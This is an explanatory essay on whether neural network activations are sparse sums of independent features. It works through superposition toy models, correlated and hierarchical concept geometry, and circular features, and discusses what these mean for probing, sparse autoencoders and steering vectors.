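# The assumption that neural networks contain sparse, independent features, and what happens to probing, dictionary learning and steering when it fails

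## The picture of activations that the three methods share

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and computes its output from the last one. Interpretability research tries to work out what the intermediate lists represent. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, and in a large language model it typically has several thousand entries. A single entry rarely tracks anything a person could name, so researchers look at directions. They pick a unit vector in the space of activations, measure how far each activation extends along it, and check whether the measurement follows some property of the input, such as whether the text is in French.

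Three methods of doing this are widely used. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a labelled concept from activations. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a large set of directions without labels. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. All three share a picture of an activation as the sum of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. A feature here means a property of the input that the network supposedly represents as a unit.

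Part of this picture is called the "linear representation hypothesis", the claim that networks represent concepts as directions, which add together to form the activation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They found that a large share of these papers base their method on the hypothesis without testing it. The picture combines several claims, and the three methods do not all need the same ones.

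### An activation as a sparse sum

Most current language models are transformers, networks that keep one running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. This running vector is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the effect of one layer on it schematically as

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's vector separately. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back, so a later layer receives the sum of everything that earlier layers contributed.

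No coordinate of the stream has a special role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that if one applied an invertible linear transformation to the stream's vectors and the inverse transformation to the weights that read them, the model would compute exactly the same thing. Meaningful directions, if there are any, can therefore point anywhere, so researchers have to find them.

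In symbols, the shared picture is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ + ε

Here x is the activation, with d entries. Each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, each coefficient aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present in the current input, and ε is an error term for whatever the sum leaves out. The number of features, m, may be far larger than d, but only a few coefficients are non-zero on any one input. This condition is called sparsity, and the average number of non-zero coefficients is called the L0. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal for the Wimbledon title. The coefficients for tennis, each player, England and a decisive win would be positive, while nearly all the others, such as those for cats and algebraic geometry, would be zero.

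### Three features in two dimensions

When m exceeds d, the directions cannot all stand at right angles to one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and a small case is enough to see both why it can work and what it costs. Take two dimensions and three features, with directions spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

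The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction (multiply matching entries and add the results). The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so each feature changes the readings of the other two, which is called interference. The following table gives the readings when one, two or all three features are present with coefficient 1. The last column shows the readings after negative values are set to zero by a ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks.

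| Features present | Activation x | Readings along f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition depends on sparsity because the readings become less accurate as more features are present at once. With one feature present, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, each is read at half its true strength. With all three, the contributions cancel and the activation is the same as if no feature were present.

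The activation in the middle row, (0.5, 0.87), is exactly −1 times f₃. If coefficients may be negative, its sparsest description is "feature 3, at −1", which is wrong. "Features 1 and 2" is the sparsest description only if we also assume that coefficients are never negative.

For any number of features, and leaving the error term aside, the reading along fᵢ equals

aᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of aⱼ × (fᵢ · fⱼ)

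so interference stays small when few coefficients are non-zero and when the dot products between directions are small. In high dimensions the second condition is easy to meet, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much room the scheme takes when at most k of m features are active at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If a single dot product has to read each feature, the requirement lies between about (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the space needed in the first case and roughly quadruples it in the second. The result also separates two things that people often run together: a model may store features as a linear sum without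 their being linearly readable.

### Where the picture came from

The sparse sum began as a model of vision. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field described small patches of natural photographs as sums of a few components from a larger learned set. These components looked like short oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Others later applied the same technique, sparse coding, to vectors that represent words. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and cites a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues, in which sparse, non-negative codes reached 92% precision on a test of human interpretability, compared with 46% for a standard dense factorisation of the word vectors.

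The idea that directions carry meaning also came from word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen", as if adding a fixed vector changed male to female. The pattern proved inconsistent. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on the test its makers reported, but under 30% on a larger and more varied one.

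To test whether a trained network would use superposition, Elhage and colleagues built one small enough to inspect completely. They generated artificial lists of coefficients, a, in which each entry was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list into a shorter vector, x = Wa, and was trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀx + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a learned offset that can remove small amounts of interference. Training penalised errors on important features more heavily.

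With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each coefficient was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because it could not filter out interference.

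In a larger run, with 400 equally important and statistically independent features in 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed small regular shapes (opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons), each in a separate subspace. The three spokes above are one such triangle. The geometry resembles that of charges repelling each other on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that it was partly specific to their toy model, and it held only for features that fired independently. When they made features fire together, the network tended to place those features at right angles, and when it had too few dimensions to do so, it merged them into one direction.

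*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formally defined linear representation, a notion that was still vague for real language models. The definition starts from pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", that differ in only one concept. Such a concept can count as linear because the differences within all its pairs line up, because a linear probe can measure it, or because adding a vector changes it. Park and colleagues proved that these notions agree under a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), which they called the causal inner product, and found such representations in the language model LLaMA-2. As Lee and colleagues note, the proof covers only the final layer, just before the model chooses its next token, while probing and steering experiments mostly get their best results from the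 middle layers.

### Claims that can come apart

The equation for x is a sum over features, so it presupposes a list of them. Elhage and colleagues favoured defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. The choice of list matters in practice. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which linear probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello identified whether a piece was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Either description can be worked out from the other by knowing whose turn it is, so the network had the information for both but represented only the second linearly.

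Even if a network has a list of features, each feature need not have a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of days of the week, which some models place around a circle. The circle lies in a plane, which is linear, but no single direction in that plane represents the day.

The assumption that features add can also fail on its own. Klindt and colleagues passed pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball and of the two together through an image model, and found that the activations for the first two summed to roughly the activation for the third. But the directions for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum for a blue triangle beside a red square as for a red triangle beside a blue square. A model that can tell these scenes apart must represent more than a sum of those four features.

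Sparsity is a claim about the inputs as much as about the network. A layer could hold d features along d perpendicular directions, all of them active on every input. This layer would satisfy the equation and every feature would be readable, but a method that looks for a few active units would be looking for sparse structure that the layer doesn't have.

Researchers often call features "independent", which can mean at least three things here. Features are statistically independent if knowing whether one fires doesn't help predict whether the others do. They are geometrically independent if their directions are nearly perpendicular, and causally independent if one can be changed without changing the others. In the toy model, the first two kinds of independence can occur separately. Its triangles contain statistically independent features whose directions overlap, and when it has enough dimensions,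 it represents features that always fire together in perpendicular directions.

A probe can also read a feature cleanly when the feature directions are not perpendicular, as long as the probe is perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". In a numerical version of their example, the direction for cat is (1, 0) and the direction for happy is (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for the cat direction and 0 for the happy direction, so it reads cat without interference from happy.

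Perpendicular directions are weak evidence of anything, because even random vectors are close to perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha and colleagues, criticizes the orthogonality that Park and colleagues reported, on the ground that orthogonality appears practically everywhere.

Causal independence depends on what later layers do with an activation. Suppose formality and politeness have perpendicular directions, but the part of the model that picks the wording of a reply responds to the sum of the two. Raising formality then changes the reply just as raising politeness would. A researcher could not predict this from the angle between the directions alone.

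The last claim is that the network uses one true list of features, called ground-truth features, which a good method would find. All the other claims could hold without it. If two features always occur together, a single merged feature describes the activations equally well. Zhao observes that no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell these two descriptions apart. Peng and colleagues prove that an exact version of the sparse sum has only one efficient list, provided the features occur in rich enough combinations. They add that the theorem does not show that real models fit the premise.

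### Probe, sparse autoencoder, steering vector

To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from one layer for many inputs, labels each input as having the concept or lacking it, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w · x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. Accuracy on held-out inputs shows how well a linear function of the activations predicts the label. High accuracy establishes that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, a distinction Lee and colleagues make. Nor does it establish that the concept has a direction along which one could change it. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) accordingly distinguishes three notions of linearity: a linear boundary between classes, a consistent direction of change, and concepts that add up.

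A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large set. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), a list usually much longer than x, and its decoder computes a reconstruction, x̂ = W_d z + b_d. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's decoder direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z)

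The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Several later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, because this penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. After training, a researcher names each latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The decoder has the same form as the equation for x, with latents in place of coefficients, but a latent may not be a ground-truth feature, because the autoencoder returns a sparse sum whether or not the model's activations consist of one.

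To steer a model, the researcher adds a steering vector v to its activations as it runs. Every activation x at the chosen layer becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector is usually a difference in means, which is the average activation on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it. A decoder direction can also serve as v. In 2024, Anthropic turned up one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and made the model's answers tend towards the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which concepts are linear and each can change without affecting the others, so steering has no side effects.

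Probe weights and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, and researchers often use one as the other. Yao and colleagues argue that they are different kinds of object. If the first coordinate of the activations is stretched tenfold, the first entry of a steering vector must grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the first weight of a probe must shrink to a tenth. In the cat and happy example, the probe (1, −1) read cat without interference, but as a steering vector it equals 2 times the cat direction minus 1.41 times the happy direction. Adding it to an activation to get more cat also makes the text much less happy.

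The table below shows which parts of the picture each method needs. Probing needs the least, as long as nobody treats the probe's weights as the concept itself. Dictionary learning needs nearly all of it. Steering doesn't need the long list of features or sparsity, but it does need causal independence, which neither of the other methods tests.

| Claim | Probe | Sparse autoencoder | Steering vector |
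|---|---|---|---|
| There is a list of separate features | No; one labelled concept is enough | Yes | No; one concept is enough |
| Each feature has one direction | Only that a linear function can read the concept | Yes; each latent has one decoder direction | Yes; the same step must change the concept on every input |
| Features add | No | Yes | Yes, at least for the added vector |
| Few features are active at once | No, though sparsity limits interference | Yes | No |
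| Statistical independence | Not for accuracy; yes if the weights are to stand for this concept alone | In part; features must sometimes occur apart | Not for the intervention; yes if a difference in means is to isolate the concept |
| Geometric independence | No; the probe must be perpendicular to the other features' directions, which may overlap | In part; a few directions must not be able to imitate another | Not sufficient, since later layers may mix perpendicular directions |
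| Causal independence | No | Not for reconstruction; yes if someone edits one latent to change one thing | Yes, for a change without side effects |
| There is one true list | No | Not for training; yes if the latents are to count as the model's own features | No |

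## How correlated and hierarchical concepts are arranged in activations

Concepts in real text rarely occur independently. A passage that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and a passage about an owl is also about a bird and an animal. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues spread independent features apart, but networks often give overlapping directions to features that occur together. This overlap can make readings of those features more accurate.

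Correlated features are by definition not statistically independent, and their directions are usually not nearly perpendicular either. Their representation can still be linear. In the arrangements that researchers have found in correlated data, each concept has a direction or a small subspace, and activations are sums of the concepts' contributions.

### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can add to the signal. Interference is usually treated as noise, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues from that view that a network computing in superposition must correct errors, and must treat feature directions differently from all other directions when it does so.

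A small case shows how. Suppose that every animal in a set of texts is either a bird or a fish, and that no text mentions both. The feature for "animal" is then active exactly when one of the other two is. The three features fit into two dimensions with these vectors:

animal = (0.82, 0), bird = (0.41, 0.71), fish = (0.41, −0.71)

The animal vector lies 60 degrees from each of the others. The table gives the dot product of the activation with each vector.

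| Features present | Activation | Readings for animal, bird, fish |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird | (1.22, 0.71) | 1, 1, 0 |
| Animal and fish | (1.22, −0.71) | 1, 0, 1 |
| Bird alone | (0.41, 0.71) | 0.33, 0.67, −0.33 |

With the three evenly spaced spokes, two features present together were each read at half strength. In this arrangement, the readings are exact for both kinds of text that occur, without a ReLU. In the first row, bird's own vector contributes 0.67 to the reading for bird, and its overlap with animal contributes the other 0.33. The contributions of animal and bird to the reading for fish cancel. When a text breaks the usual pattern, as in the last row, the reading for bird is too low, and the reading for animal is 0.33 although animal is absent.

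Prieto and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, with one matrix W for both compressing and reconstructing. It estimates each coefficient as

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² aᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) aⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the column of W for feature i and need not have length 1. The term with aᵢ is the signal and the sum is the interference. Whether the sum helps depends on the covariance of the features, a matrix that records how strongly each pair varies together. In the example this matrix has rank two, because the texts differ in only two ways although they have three features. If the rank is no larger than the number of dimensions, the best linear autoencoder projects the data onto the subspace they already occupy and loses nothing. The interference on feature i then equals exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) aᵢ. It supplies whatever the signal lacks, and it is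 zero when the feature is absent. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a covariance without full rank can confine the variation to a subspace from which a linear readout can recover it.

The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank. A few principal components (the directions along which data vary most) account for much of the variation, and the remaining variation produces errors like those in the last row of the table. A ReLU with a negative offset can remove some of these errors, so a network can use both mechanisms at once.

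Helpful interference also needs smaller weights. To filter interference out, a network has to keep each feature's own signal near full strength, so every wᵢ needs a length of about 1, and the squared weights add up to about m, the number of features. For a projection onto d dimensions, they add up to only d. (Prieto and colleagues swap m and d.) In the example the totals are 3 and 2, but for 10,000 features in 200 dimensions they would be about 10,000 and 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection, and so does a small number of dimensions.

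Prieto and colleagues found that the way a ReLU autoencoder arranged correlated features depended on how many dimensions it had. They generated 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, so that each was most correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a linear one did. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs and filtered out the interference. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

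### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as prepositions, and cut the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They turned each block into a list of 10,000 zeros and ones showing which of these words appeared in it. About 1.6 million such lists were the training data. Because the features are the words themselves, the researchers knew the true features, which are unknown for a language model.

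With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms, formed clear clusters in two-dimensional plots. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Both results fit the argument about weights. They may also explain why other researchers have found clusters of related features in language models. If those features were independent, they would spread apart rather than cluster.

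In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months formed a circle. This matches the data, where January appears in more blocks with December and February than with August, and the two leading principal components of the month data trace a ring. No two month directions were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder without a ReLU recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 (an R² of 1 means perfect prediction). Seasonal words lay near the months they accompany, so December adds to the estimate for "Christmas" when both words occur. In a block that names every month, the months' contributions to that estimate nearly cancel.

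How well the network reconstructs a word can depend heavily on context. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network "Beatles" as the only word, it barely reconstructed the word. In real blocks, the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames was above 0.5, and 81% of the validation blocks containing "Beatles" produced a better reconstruction of it than the single-word input did. The network reconstructs "Beatles" partly from the words around it, and the offset and ReLU keep the estimate low when those words appear without "Beatles".

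Few words behaved like the months. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the threshold they set, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. Even the words that needed a non-linear decoder were stored as directions that add, despite the correlations, because the encoder is linear by construction. Different groups of words also stopped overlapping at different network sizes. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

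The experiment shows that word statistics and limited space alone can produce clusters and circles. It does not show that language models work this way, because its network only has to reconstruct a list of words, not compute anything from them, whereas a language model has to predict the next token.

### Circles that co-occurrence cannot explain

Some networks contain similar shapes even though nothing in their inputs is correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one city to another, such as north-west, using pairs drawn from the 1,000 most populous US cities. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any others. The network still developed a map of the cities, and a linear probe fitted to some of them predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98.

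To explain this, they distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "January", and a classifier can read it. A value-coding feature carries a number, such as a latitude, which a linear regression can read. When a network represents two such numbers, plotting its activations along their directions gives a map or a circle without any superposition. (How models use circles and curves for continuous variables is a subject of its own.)

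The city network relied mostly on the coordinates. When the researchers kept only the subspace containing them and substituted average values for the other dimensions, which made up over 90% of the total, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%. A network that added numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock gave a similar result, with 94% accuracy when only the relevant sines and cosines remained and 3% without them.

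A circle in a plot can therefore have two different causes. The months in the Wikipedia experiment are 12 separate features whose directions overlap because the words occur together, while the clock-like circle comes from two numbers that the network computes with. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape matches the co-occurrences in the data. This check may not distinguish the two causes in a language model, because months that are close in the calendar also tend to occur together in text.

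### Animals, birds and mammals

Hierarchy is a strict form of correlation, because a more specific concept never occurs without the general one. The 2023 definition by Park, Choe and Veitch required contrasting word pairs, which "is an animal" does not have. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition to cover such concepts.

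Park and colleagues worked at the final layer, where a model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the activation with that token's unembedding vector. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds between "owl" and "dog" by the dot product of v with the difference between their unembedding vectors. They require that adding the vector for "animal" make animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. The "animal" vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the unembedding vectors for "owl" and "dog", and it must have the same dot product with the unembedding vector of every animal word. That shared value also fixes the vector's length, so the concept has a definite magnitude as well as a direction.

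From this requirement they proved that certain pairs of vectors are perpendicular:

- "animal" and the difference "bird − animal"
- "animal" and the difference "bird − mammal"
- "animal − plant" and "bird − mammal"
- "animal − organism" and "bird − animal"

The vector for "bird" is thus the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. In coordinates, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 1, 0) and "mammal" (1, 0, 1). The refinements in this example are perpendicular to "animal" and to each other, but "bird" lies 45 degrees from "animal" and 60 degrees from "mammal" because all three vectors share the "animal" component. This overlap causes trouble for sparse autoencoders, which have to distinguish the three vectors to find a separate direction for each concept.

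Sibling categories form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not make "fish" more likely without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird". If a model can assign any combination of probabilities to the three categories, their vectors must form a triangle.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on two language models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma they estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. For each noun category they fitted a vector to 70% of its words and held out the rest. The held-out words' projections onto that vector were close to the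 value the theory predicts, and random words' projections were close to zero, also as predicted. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words' projections were close to zero too.

They also added the vector for "animal − plant" to activations. On average, the log-odds between animal and plant words rose by 5.1, while those between reptile and mammal words fell by 0.06. The reptile–mammal changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for an individual pair of words often changed by a factor of three in either direction. At the final layer, the change in log-odds is the dot product between the added vector and the difference of the two words' unembedding vectors, whatever the text. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again and is not an independent test of how the model behaves.

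### How much of the hierarchy is an artefact

In a space with 2,048 dimensions, like Gemma-2B's, nearly any two vectors are almost perpendicular, and whitening pushes vectors further apart. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same patterns for categories of random words and even for an untrained unembedding matrix. If a vocabulary had no more words than the model has dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. For any group of words and any subgroup within it, the group's average would then be perpendicular to the difference between the two averages, even if the grouping were arbitrary. The critique also showed that words for joy were perpendicular to those for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

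Kiho Park replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He said that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy, and that when he estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. He also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and his group added several.

The refinement was far from perpendicular to a randomly chosen category used in place of the true parent, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Shuffled vectors did reproduce it, because the words in "mammal" are also in "animal" and this overlap alone is enough to produce the perpendicularity. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The real vectors stayed perpendicular, but the shuffled ones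 did not, with cosines around −0.2. This means that different animal words share a component that words in a made-up category would not.

There is therefore real evidence for the perpendicular refinements. The evidence for the simplices is much weaker, because a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions would almost always form a simplex too. The perpendicularity also depends on whitening. Park and colleagues found that it disappeared when they measured ordinary angles. Their way of choosing the inner product works only at the final layer, and *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that their method cannot handle a concept longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as a baseball player.

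Even a real hierarchy in the geometry may serve no purpose in the model, because it can arise from word co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. In their taxonomy of organisms, the fitted measure of co-occurrence falls by about 70% with each step along the tree. They proved that if this measure depends only on distance in the tree and keeps falling as distance grows, the leading principal components of word2vec, an older set of word vectors computed from such statistics, must separate broad branches before narrow ones. For example, a component that separates birds from fish comes after one that separates animals from plants, because it splits words that often occur together and so accounts for less of the co-occurrence.

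Nava and Wyart confirmed this order in word2vec and also found it in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors. They conclude that the approximately perpendicular refinements can follow from pairwise word statistics, without the exact concept vectors that Park and colleagues postulate. This agrees with the Wikipedia experiment, where circles and clusters also came from co-occurrence. It makes a tidy hierarchy in the vectors weaker evidence that the model controls "animal" and "bird" separately.

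### Independent processes in perpendicular subspaces

Networks do sometimes represent different variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by five hidden random processes running in parallel. Each token encoded all five outputs at one step, but nothing in the 432 possible tokens marked them as combinations.

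Each of the five processes has three hidden states, so predicting one from its past takes two numbers, and tracking all five separately takes 10 dimensions. Tracking every combination of their hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

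The network also separated processes that were not statistically independent. In another experiment, each process depended on the outputs of the ones before it, which made their hidden states correlated. Representing the processes separately loses no information if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the current token is known, each hidden state evolves independently of the others. When Shai and colleagues broke this condition, networks still began with separate subspaces, with some loss of accuracy, and added dimensions only later in training.

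*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) extended the result to two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. A linear probe recovered the probabilities for each agent's hidden state with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing only the part of the activation that tracked one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the values the replacement should have produced. This is direct evidence of causal independence, which measuring angles cannot provide. The independence did not hold for every process tested, however, and coarse-graining, which merges distinct actions into one observed symbol, could break it.

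These findings are compatible with those of Prieto and colleagues, because the networks differed greatly in how many dimensions they had relative to what they needed to represent. Shai and colleagues' transformers had 120 dimensions for a task that needed 10, and no weight decay. In the experiments with clusters and months, the Wikipedia networks had at most a tenth as many dimensions as words. A large language model has many more concepts than dimensions and usually trains with weight decay, so it is safer to expect most of its concepts to overlap.

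The separate subspaces are also weaker evidence for on-or-off features than they might seem, because each holds a pair of numbers that changes continuously with the text, and no single direction in it represents the process.

### Groups of overlapping features

A network can let features within a group overlap while keeping the groups themselves separate. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. A method that returns five separate vectors does not report this grouping.

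When correlated or hierarchical features share space because of how they relate, their overlap is structural. Incidental interference occurs when a network reuses dimensions for concepts that almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Someone interpreting a model would want to remove this interference while preserving the structural overlap.

To find groups of features, Ivanov and colleagues use the matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator, which stays the same when the features are reordered. Its eigenvectors are the directions that F stretches without rotating, and its eigenvalues are the amounts of stretching. In the example, F stretches everything in the triangle's plane by 1.5, because three features of length 1 share two dimensions, and everything along the coin line by 2, because two features of length 1 share one dimension. An eigenspace contains all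 the directions with the same eigenvalue. For each feature, they compute the fraction of its squared length that lies in each eigenspace, and these fractions form the feature's spectral measure. Rock lies entirely in the plane and heads entirely on the line. Components in different eigenspaces cannot interfere with each other.

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each feature provably settles in a single eigenspace once the features use up all the available capacity, which accounts for the separate triangles, pairs and pentagons. Correlated features are harder to group this way. If a network has found the ideal projection described by Prieto and colleagues, F stretches every direction by exactly 1, so all the features fall into one eigenspace however they cluster, and the eigenvalues can't be used to tell the groups apart. Nor can they separate two triangles, which both have the eigenvalue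 1.5. The method also requires knowing the feature directions, which researchers are still trying to find in language models.

### Narrow angles and wrong answers

If the directions for different concepts overlap in a way that suits their usual combinations, a model may make mistakes on other combinations. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the angle between two concepts predicts a model's failure to combine them. In theory, sparse features in superposition can be recovered without loss even when their directions are close. But recovery becomes more sensitive to noise as the directions get closer, and Lu and colleagues expected real models to be noisy enough for this to matter. Their score for predicting failure rises with the absolute cosine between the two concepts' representations, and it can be computed without running the model on the combination.

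The first experiments used small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns commands such as "jump left twice" into actions. The models made more errors on commands whose parts were represented at narrower angles to each other, across model sizes and amounts of training coverage.

They then gave three language models questions such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, keeping only those where the model could answer each step separately. They subtracted the average activation for each prompt type before measuring angles, because the raw angles mostly reflected prompt type. When they grouped the questions by score, accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B fell as the overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed a similar pattern. Grouping averages out differences between individual questions, so the correlation overstates how well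 overlap predicts a single answer.

Angles also predicted errors when models had to recall facts in other languages. Lu and colleagues compared the activation for a fact in English with a subspace estimated from text in the other language. The score beat the baseline in every case except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Qwen, which had bilingual training, may store facts directly in Chinese and so not need to combine a fact with a language.

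Nobody changed the angles in these language models to see whether the errors changed too, so similar questions might be hard to combine for another reason. If interference is the cause, the result fits well with helpful interference. In the example with birds and fish, overlapping vectors gave exact readings for combinations in the data but wrong ones for a bird without an animal, which the data did not contain. Questions that chain unrelated facts resemble that missing combination. Co-occurrence cannot fully explain the errors, because in SCAN the angles still predicted them after Lu and colleagues checked for it.

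A better test would compare common and rare combinations whose directions are at the same angle. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) offers a suitable measure, effective interference, which combines the cosine between two directions with how often and how strongly both features are active. Two nearly identical directions can still score close to zero if their features are never active together.

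## Concepts arranged on circles and curves

Researchers have found that networks often place the values of concepts such as temperature, date or the length of a line of text along a circle or curve that takes up two or more dimensions. A network could instead store each value as a distance along a single direction, using the feature's coefficient, which is the only number a feature has in the sparse sum. A concept arranged on a circle has no single vector of its own, unlike the overlapping features for "animal" and "bird".

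### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a concept spread over a plane proves little by itself. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore defined when several dimensions count as one feature. They let a feature's value be a list of numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the list into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

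- a and b are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues give the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The values fall into two separate groups, and in one of them b is always zero, so that this group needs fewer dimensions. Their example is dog breeds, with one axis for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Points spread evenly around a unit circle form an irreducible feature. Their two coordinates are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the circle does not remove this dependence. No large group of the points fits in one dimension either, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two places.

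Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores to measure how close they come. The first is the smallest mutual information (how much you can learn about one quantity from another) between the two parts across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that lie near a single line. A good candidate has a high first score and a low second score.

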